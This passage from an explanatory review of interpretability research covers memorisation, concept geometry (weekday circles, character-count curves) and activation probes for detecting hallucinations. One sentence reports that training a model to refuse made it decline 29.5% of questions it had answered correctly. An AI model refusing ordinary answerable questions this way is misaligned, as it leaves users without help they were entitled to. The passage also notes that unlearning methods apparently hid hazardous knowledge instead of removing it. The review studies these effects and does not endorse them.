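The results for different kinds of fact may explain the result for arithmetic. Accuracy barely fell on facts about which city is the largest in a country, but it fell by 78% relative to the original on the chief executives of companies. The model has to memorise both, but training text mentions the first kind more often. The ranking by frequency is rough because it comes from an earlier model with different training data. Still, the results suggest that average curvature depends on how often the model uses a direction, as well as on whether the direction serves a fact or a procedure.

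A general procedure used on few texts would then look flat too. In the example with 1,000 texts, an addition mechanism with a curvature of 1 on ten of them would average 0.01, well below the average for the single memorised text's direction. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers, months and hours carry out a general procedure, but most text doesn't involve addition. If OLMo has a similar mechanism, the edit could damage it even if the model hasn't memorised any sums.

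Merullo and colleagues concede that their results fit either a set of narrow rules, as Nikankin and colleagues describe, or a precise general method like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Measuring curvature on many sums instead of general text might distinguish between these explanations. A general method should have directions with high average curvature across many different sums, whereas each memorised answer should have its own directions.

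*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (October 2026), a follow-up on image generators, found a similar limit. It measures how sharply the loss changes with the input image rather than with the weights. As the model began to memorise, the curvature on training images diverged from that on new images, but the curvature at a particular image didn't show how often the model copied it.

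A fall in recitation after an edit does not prove that the memories are gone, because the edit may have removed only the model's ability to retrieve them. Merullo and colleagues expect that some would return after further training. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

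### What models learn from which documents

Google DeepMind's team suggested another approach to memorised facts, which is to explain a network's answers by tracing them to its training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) did this for two language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. It searched 2.5 billion tokens of the training data for the documents that most influenced the models' answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

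The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. In mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents for these problems often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. This suggests that the models learned a method from many worked examples instead of retrieving stored answers.

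This result seems to conflict with the damage that Merullo and colleagues' edit did to mathematics, but the sheep problem shows how both could be right. The edited model still chose the right numbers to multiply and add, which a worked example would teach, but it got the addition wrong. A model could learn the steps of a solution as a general procedure and still depend on rarely used weights for each calculation. Even if a model learns facts and methods from different documents, it may not store them in different weights, since training adjusts the same matrices for both.

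Some researchers have tried to separate facts from procedures by changing the order of training. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a method that trains a model on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before training it on ordinary text. The aim is for the model to learn ways of manipulating information before it learns facts. This initial training improved later training on language, code and mathematics. An earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that different kinds of procedural data improve different reasoning skills, and investigated where in the network the useful structures are.

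However, better performance doesn't show that facts and procedures are stored in more separate weights. Researchers could test for that separation by applying the curvature edit to two models, one trained with the warm-up and one without. If the warm-up keeps procedures apart from facts, the model trained with it should lose less arithmetic ability when the edit removes its memorised text.

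## Whether learned patterns have simple or complex representations

Small networks that learn modular addition often place numbers on a few circles, and one line is enough to describe the arrangement. Researchers disagree about whether the concepts in a language model are as tidy. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "simple", which can mean three things:

- The concept lies along one direction in activation space, so a single number records how strongly it is present.
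- The concept needs several numbers, but together they trace out a recognisable shape, such as a circle.
- A short rule generates the whole arrangement, such as "day n is n sevenths of the way round the circle".

A representation can have simple parts but require a long description. If a model represented each of 1,500 athletes with a separate direction, each direction would be simple, but describing all of them would take 1,500 entries.

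Whether representations are simple or complex matters to every view of the right level for describing a network's algorithm. Weight-splitting methods such as VPD look for parts that each read one direction and write one direction, so they would split a curved concept into several parts that someone would have to recombine. A single neuron can't write a circle either, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector. Explaining a network through its learned patterns depends most on those patterns having short descriptions, since otherwise the explanation could be as long as a list of the weights. The heuristics view would gain support if one concept, such as addition, had many unrelated representations for different contexts.

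### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the most common assumption about how networks represent concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each a is the direction of one feature, and each z is that feature's strength in the current text. There can be far more features than dimensions, but only a few have a strength above zero at any time. Sparse autoencoders rely on the same assumption.

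The evidence for the hypothesis is that simple probes can read many properties from activations, adding a vector to the activations often changes behaviour in the intended way, and sparse autoencoders find many readable features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this that it is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because showing that one feature isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are. They therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and test data for every claim.

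Word-vector arithmetic, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving "queen", was 75% accurate on one set of analogies but less than 30% accurate on a larger set. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, which suggested a complicated representation. Linear probes for whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent were 99% accurate, so the network did have a simple representation, but of whose disc it was rather than its colour.

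How simply a model represents a relation also seems to depend on how often the relation appears in text. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found linear representations in two models for common relations, such as a country and its capital, but not for rare ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

### Room for many directions

Four dimensions have room for only four perpendicular directions. If we allow overlaps (dot products) of up to 0.5, there is room for 12, counting opposite directions as one. These are the four axes and the eight directions that have weights of equal size on all four axes, such as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, ½, −½). The number grows quickly in higher dimensions, and a similar construction fits 525,312 directions into 1,024 dimensions with no overlap larger than 1/32.

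Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. When a neuron or probe multiplies the activation by one feature's direction, every other active feature that overlaps with it adds a small error. With eight other features active at a strength of 1, the total error is at most 8/32, or 0.25. With 64, it could reach 2, which is twice the signal, though errors with random signs would mostly cancel and leave about 0.25.

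Garg and colleagues proved how many dimensions a network needs to keep such errors small in the worst case. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but roughly with the square of the number active at once. The square arises because doubling the number of active features requires halving the overlaps, which takes about four times as many dimensions.

They also showed that storing features as directions doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can read them. A more complicated decoding procedure would need far fewer dimensions, with the number growing only in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. A single neuron can't carry out this procedure, and adding a nonlinearity and a bias to the probe hardly helps. Features could therefore be simple directions that the next layer can't quickly use.

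The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3 then has the activation (3.8, 2.4). The dot product of this activation with (1, 0) is 3.8, not the correct cat strength of 2. The dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly 2, because that vector is perpendicular to "happy". This makes (1, −0.75) a perfect probe for "cat", but it may be a poor steering vector, because adding it to the activation to strengthen "cat" would also weaken "happy".

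### Circles for weekdays and months

The days of the week don't fit on a line, because numbering them from 1 to 7 puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are consecutive. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need more than one dimension.

Engels and colleagues set two conditions for a truly multi-dimensional feature: no rotation may split it into independent parts, and none may split it into alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Latitude and longitude fail the first condition, so they are better described as two separate features, even though together they take two numbers. A circle meets the first condition because its coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0.

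The researchers grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders into clusters and scored each cluster on these conditions. In GPT-2, the clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, and all three formed circles. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for weekdays and months. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

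To find out whether models use the circles, the team gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

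The intervention shows that the models read the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add by moving round it. Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B converts months to numbers and adds them in the ordinary way, also looked for the circle at the point where the model does the sum. Information about the answer appears at the last token by layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for it there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a months question at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". The model seems to use the circle to store months before and after the calculation, and to do the calculation elsewhere.

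### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle also has points between the days, and researchers disagree about whether those points mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that the phrase "very early on Monday" moves the activation for Monday towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along such curves closely match differences in the model's output.

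In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation round the circle at a steady speed in layer 2. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. The change was smoother when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, which may explain why other researchers had seen a continuous circle.

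Times of day shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by 6.3 degrees at most, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" along the circle towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour hardly changed. Moving the activation in a direction outside the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model stores the time of day somewhere else. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations were clustered around the seven days, and the gaps between the days were empty.

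The weekday representation is therefore better described as seven points arranged in a circle. This description is still short, but it implies that not every point on the circle has a meaning. A researcher who steers a model halfway between two days may be putting it into a state that never occurs naturally.

### A curve for counting characters

A quantity with many more values gives a better test of continuous shapes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track the number of characters on the current line, although its input consists of tokens rather than characters.

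The model stores the number of characters on the current line along a twisting curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe explains 98.5% of the count's variance. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Removing these dimensions in an early layer raised the loss sharply only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the line, changing the count within these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

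A straight line would be a poor way to store the count, partly because it would have to be very long. If neighbouring counts must be at least 1 unit apart to be distinguishable, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. A curve can keep neighbouring points apart with vectors that are all about the same length.

A curve also lets the model detect the end of the line. An attention head compares the current character count with the width of an earlier line by multiplying their vectors. If each were a single number, 45 characters on a 50-character line would score 45 × 50 = 2,250, but 30 characters on an 80-character line would score higher, at 2,400, even though the end is still 50 characters away.

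Now suppose that both numbers lie on a circle, with 6 degrees for each character, and that the head turns the count forward by 30 degrees, or five characters. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when five characters remain and 0 when 20 or 50 remain, whatever the line width. This simplified circle would repeat after 60 characters, but the extra dimensions of the real curve help to avoid that problem.

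Claude has attention heads that help estimate how many characters remain on a line, using different offsets. The output of one head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads together give a precise estimate. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

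The same representation can be described with ten features from a dictionary, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but say that the features impose a "complexity tax" because they break one curve into many pieces with many interactions. The features were still essential for finding the curve. The team made little progress when it first tried probes and interventions without them, because it was looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar position features in openly available models, and reported that automatic labels often missed the features' role in counting.

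The curve is simpler than the list of features only for someone who already knows that the model is counting characters. Sorting activations by a number is easy, but knowing how to sort them for a concept such as irony is much harder.

### Shapes that come from the data

Some of these shapes can be predicted without looking inside a model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this regularity produces a circle for months in simple models of word vectors, and a smooth curve for years. Large language models matched these predictions. The circle persisted even after they removed every sentence that mentions two months, presumably because other words, such as those related to seasons,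 carry the same information.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain why language models arrange objects in the night sky on a sphere.

This is good evidence that some representations have short descriptions, since a rule about the text generates the whole shape. It also limits what we can learn about the algorithm from finding a neat shape, because the circle for months would appear in a model trained on ordinary text whether or not the model used it to calculate.

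### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest argument that learned patterns are inherently complex comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, each used in different contexts, and entangled when these mechanisms also interfere with unrelated ones. In an image generator, for instance, changing a person's hair colour might also change the trees in the background.

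One study compared networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position as input and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's output at every pixel shows everything that neuron does, whereas no such complete plot is possible for a neuron in a language model.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred variations on them. Over many generations, this process produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train a network that had the same layout but started with random weights, and the skull it produces looks identical to the first.

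The evolved network represents the image with left-right symmetry from the early layers on, and it has separate neurons for features such as the mouth and eyes. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final image, and the hidden neurons form irregular patterns. Changing single weights in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

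The trained network might still have tidy features along directions that don't match individual neurons. To check, the team looked at other directions in the activations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

The comparison shows that a network can produce perfect output by a needlessly complicated method. It is weak evidence about language models, because the networks are tiny and each learned only one image. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing from learning that faces are symmetrical, but one that must draw millions of faces might benefit a lot. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify the pieces of the representation, and leave testing this for later.

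Aiming directly at a target may matter more than the choice of algorithm, so gradient descent isn't necessarily the cause either. In an earlier experiment, the kind of evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder uses produced bloated networks when it had to reach a fixed target image without human guidance. In Picbreeder itself, users kept symmetrical shapes long before anyone saw a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry.

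For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd failures as evidence. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but they argue that its internal representations could still be fractured, like the skull network's. That is possible, but it means good behaviour can never count against the hypothesis, so only evidence from inside the models can settle it.

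The evidence is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate mechanism for each. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) searched separately for a circuit for each cyclic task and found that the circuits shared few neurons. However, a network can contain several circuits that are each sufficient for a task, so two searches may return different neurons even when the tasks share a mechanism. Othello-GPT's rule for a single square is more consistent with fractured representations.

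*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tested the other half of the hypothesis, entanglement, with artificial data made of independent parts. With three parts that each have ten possible states, a network could track the probability of each of the 1,000 combinations, or track the parts separately with 30 numbers. The trained transformers represented the parts separately, even when they had more than enough dimensions to represent every combination. Gradient descent can therefore find the simpler representation without help, at least when the data divides this neatly.

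### Mappings that fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a search for complicated representations can become meaningless when it uses more flexible tools, even though such tools seem a sensible choice.

To test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers commonly choose a step of the algorithm and a reversible mapping that translates activations into a form where some of the numbers stand for that step. They then run the network on two inputs, copy those numbers from one run to the other, and translate the result back into an activation. The network passes the test if it now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the activation space.

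Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a perfect mapping exists between any network that solves a task and practically any algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different activation in each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. A flexible enough mapping can then identify both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give this answer. Because the mapping itself computes the answer, passing the test gives no information about how the network solves the task.

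They also trained such mappings in practice, on a task like the one about Mary and John, in which a model has to name the person who receives the drink. The mappings, which were themselves small neural networks, fitted a simple algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The version of Pythia with 410 million weights began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but a mapping with eight layers fitted almost perfectly from the start. A linear mapping fitted almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and how well it fitted roughly tracked how well the model did the task.

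That pattern favours linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may add something that isn't in the model. Linear mappings can still pick out the plane that contains the weekday circle or the six dimensions of the character count, but they would miss stranger arrangements, such as the onion-like concentric layers in which some small recurrent networks store the position of a token.

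A better safeguard is to test the mapping on inputs it wasn't trained on. When the team trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, as one would expect if it had memorised its answers. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that limited data is enough to learn one that works on new inputs.

Another option is to count the mapping as part of the explanation. A one-line algorithm is no longer a short explanation if connecting it to the activations takes an eight-layer neural network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some theoretical support for preferring short descriptions. It proves that if activations are exactly a sparse sum of features, and the features occur in enough combinations, any other dictionary that isn't wasteful must use at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. Under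 those conditions, the shortest description would also be the correct one. Real activations fit this formula only approximately, and sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, so we can't yet use the theorem to determine which features a language model has.

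## Whether activations show that an answer was reasoned or made up

Someone could know exactly how a model represents cities and countries and still not know why it called Sydney the capital of Australia. The model might have memorised the wrong fact, worked the answer out from something else it remembered, or guessed. Users care about the difference because language models hallucinate, or make fluent statements that are false or have no basis in their input or training. If activations showed which statements were hallucinated, software could warn users while the model was still writing.

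A model can recall an answer, compute it step by step or guess it, and an answer produced in any of these ways can be true or false. How the answer was produced depends on what happened inside the model, while its truth depends on the world. People discussing hallucination often confuse these three origins with one another and with truth.

| Origin | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "Canberra is Australia's capital" | "Sydney is Australia's capital" |
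| Computation | "17 × 6 is 102" | "Australia's capital is on the coast", inferred from a memory that it is Sydney |
| Guesswork | "She plays basketball", about an unknown athlete who does | "She plays basketball", about an unknown athlete who plays tennis |

The model reasoned soundly about the coast from a false memory, and it guessed correctly about basketball without any basis. A detector of false answers should therefore flag only the answer about the coast, and a detector of made-up answers should flag only the one about basketball. Researchers have to test separately whether an answer is true and how the model produced it. They can check the answer against a reference book, but to learn how the model produced it they need evidence from inside the model, preferably from an experiment that changes a supposed step.

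One answer can also come from several processes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model reasoned in two steps, but each step used a memorised fact, and a shortcut also contributed to the answer.

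### Training and scoring a probe

Most attempts to detect hallucinations train a probe on a model's activations. Researchers run the model on thousands of questions, record an activation vector h for each answer, and label the answer 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1. An activation of (2, 1) gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which σ converts to 0.73, the probe's estimate of the chance that the answer is false. An activation of (1, 2) gives −1.5, which σ converts to 0.18.

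Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's loss, which is −ln p for a false answer and −ln(1 − p) for a true one. If p is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 for a false answer and 1.31 for a true one.

Researchers then test the probe on new answers, usually with a measure called AUC (or AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two true ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

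A probe can use anything that differs between the two groups of answers. If a model makes more mistakes about obscure people, a probe could do well by detecting obscure names. A high AUC shows that the activations contain something that tends to accompany errors, but it doesn't show what that is.

### Reading the answer itself

Earlier probes usually read the last token of the question or of the reply. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) instead reads the token that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". It studies four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on ten datasets, and counts every error as a hallucination, including mistakes in arithmetic. Reading the answer token helped considerably, as the AUCs for one model, Mistral-7b-instruct, show.

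| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score based on output probabilities | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe at the end of the question can only estimate whether the model is likely to get the question right, because the model hasn't answered yet. Probes score higher at the answer, which suggests that the activations there also contain information about the particular answer.

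The team tested this further by sampling 30 answers to each question and using the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of trivia question, including ones that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. Question difficulty can't explain the gain, because all 30 answers were to the same question. The probe might still have used a cue other than truth, such as how familiar the answer was. But the activations contained useful information that the model didn't use when generating its answers.

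### New kinds of question

A general detector of falsehood should work on any subject. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. The probes rarely did better than the model's output probabilities, which can be used without looking at activations. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a probe that ranked answers the wrong way round as a success. An AUC of 0.3 was counted as 0.7, so no probe could score below 0.5.

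The probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The team concluded that models have several signals of correctness for different skills, and no universal one.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had more success with broader training data. They asked models for long, detailed replies on subjects such as court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or unsupported. The probe scored every token, and each detail received its highest token score, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.

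On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. The best uncertainty-based method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. When training could also make small adjustments to the language model, the probe's AUC rose to 0.90. Both versions of the probe did about as well on medical questions, which weren't in the training data. They also reached 0.86 and 0.88 on mathematics problems, although their training had only covered factual details. Orgad and colleagues had also seen some transfer from trivia to mathematics, and couldn't explain it.

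Probes trained only on short trivia answers did about 0.10 worse on long replies, so the choice of training data matters. The labels also contained mistakes. In a test, Claude caught 81% of planted errors but wrongly flagged 16% of correct details.

An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors in practice. With a threshold that flags 10% of correct details, the stronger version catches 72% of the unsupported ones. If a reply contains 100 details and ten are invented, it would flag about seven of the ten and nine of the 90 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The team also tried stopping the model whenever the score got too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

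A probe trained on one model could also find invented details in text written by another, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that test, the first model only reads the text, so its activations can't contain a record of how the other model produced it. The probe must rely on the text and on what the first model has learned about the subject. It is therefore useful for finding false details but gives little evidence of whether the other model recalled, computed or guessed them.

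### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model might avoid many hallucinations if it could detect that it had never learned about the person or thing in a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a mechanism that does this in two Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

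They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on only one of these groups. A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the best "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

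Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also drastic, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations.

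The team also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names, and adding the "unknown" feature to a familiar name reduced their attention to it in the same way. So the feature affects whether the model retrieves facts as well as whether it refuses.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definite record of him. Its "can't answer" features appear to be active by default when it acts as an assistant. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". Strengthening the "known" features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

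Without the question-and-answer format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable there, because in ordinary text a sport usually follows those words. Later training to be an assistant taught the model to decline instead.

This circuit also explains a hallucination that the researchers hadn't induced. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name weakly activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the features for refusing. When the researchers inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to make the model answer, whether or not it could recall what he had written.

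The account is incomplete, though. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect.

### False answers from real associations

Karpathy's case is a problem for hallucination probes, because the model did retrieve something it had learned about him. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many false answers come from the same recall process as true ones. For example, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago could correctly say he worked there or wrongly say he was born there. People make such mistakes too. The paper's example of a true answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.

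Cheang and colleagues collected 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B and the same number from Mistral-7B. For each false answer, they blocked attention to the name in the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the team called the answer an associated hallucination. Otherwise it was unassociated, meaning that the model had relied less on the name. The team then tested how well various signals could separate each group from correct answers. These are the AUCs for LLaMA:

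| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views (last row) don't measure anything inside the model, yet they identify unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do. Much of the apparent success of truth probes on questions like these may come from detecting that a name is obscure.

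Only 16% of LLaMA's false answers were associated hallucinations, but the share was higher for well-known subjects. Among the most viewed names, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so about three in ten errors were associated, the kind that is hard to detect. People probably ask about famous subjects more often, so these errors may be more common in practice than in the dataset.

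The same difficulty arose when LLaMA was trained to refuse. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues chose false answers that depended heavily on the name. They acknowledge this for attention. They also found the same resemblance when they altered the activations at the name and at the last token, which they hadn't used to sort the answers. An AUC of 0.69 is better than chance. Their best probe read the last token in the last layer, but Orgad and colleagues usually got their best results at the answer, in middle to later layers, so a probe placed there might do somewhat better.

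Orgad and colleagues' results, however, also suggest that errors are easiest to detect when the model has no settled answer. They sorted trivia questions by the 30 sampled answers. Probes could identify questions with many different answers fairly well (AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but did worse at identifying questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer (AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67).

These results count against using activations as a general test of truth, but they are fairly encouraging for distinguishing recall from guesswork. If a probe classifies a false association the same way as a true fact but detects answers that barely depend on the name, it is responding to how the model produced the answer, so it would be a mistake to call it a lie detector or a truth detector.

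### A direction for reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) claims that one direction in the residual stream separates recall from computation, which none of these probes was designed to do. To find this direction, r, the researchers averaged the activations for questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and subtracted the average for questions that need memory, such as asking for a capital city. They studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and r separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages.

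GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question in one large collection needed. These scores closely tracked where each question's activation lay along r, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle.

Adding a multiple of r to the activations improved the models' answers to reasoning questions, but by very different amounts. On the reasoning questions in that collection, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% for Gemma2-9B but only from 20.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-7B. On a standard set of school maths problems, accuracy rose by between 0.8 and 4.1 points. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on separate questions from the same sources.

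However, the labels describe questions, not answers. Hong and colleagues measured the activation at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A model can answer a maths problem from memory if the problem was in its training data, and it can use other facts to work out one it doesn't remember. So r might represent that the question is about maths or looks hard, rather than the process the model then uses to answer it.

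Their best evidence about process comes from maths problems altered to have different numbers but the same structure. Weakening r reduced accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the originals but had to calculate the rest. But a difference between average scores doesn't show how the model reached any particular answer.

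Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much of such a separation could come from wording. He used 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions, matched for length. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, one direction separated the two groups perfectly, but a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, had an AUC of 0.99. Hong and colleagues' comparison across languages makes it less likely that wording explains their whole result, but Nabi's test shows that a perfect score may reflect little more than differences in wording.

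Nabi also compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. A new direction fitted to that version still separated the questions perfectly, but it was on average about 63 degrees from the original. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so anyone relying on such a direction would have to check it again after each round of training.

### A square root and a cosine

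Researchers have to trace a particular answer to find out how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues did this for three maths problems, comparing the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out with its attribution graphs, which show how features inside the model contribute to an answer.

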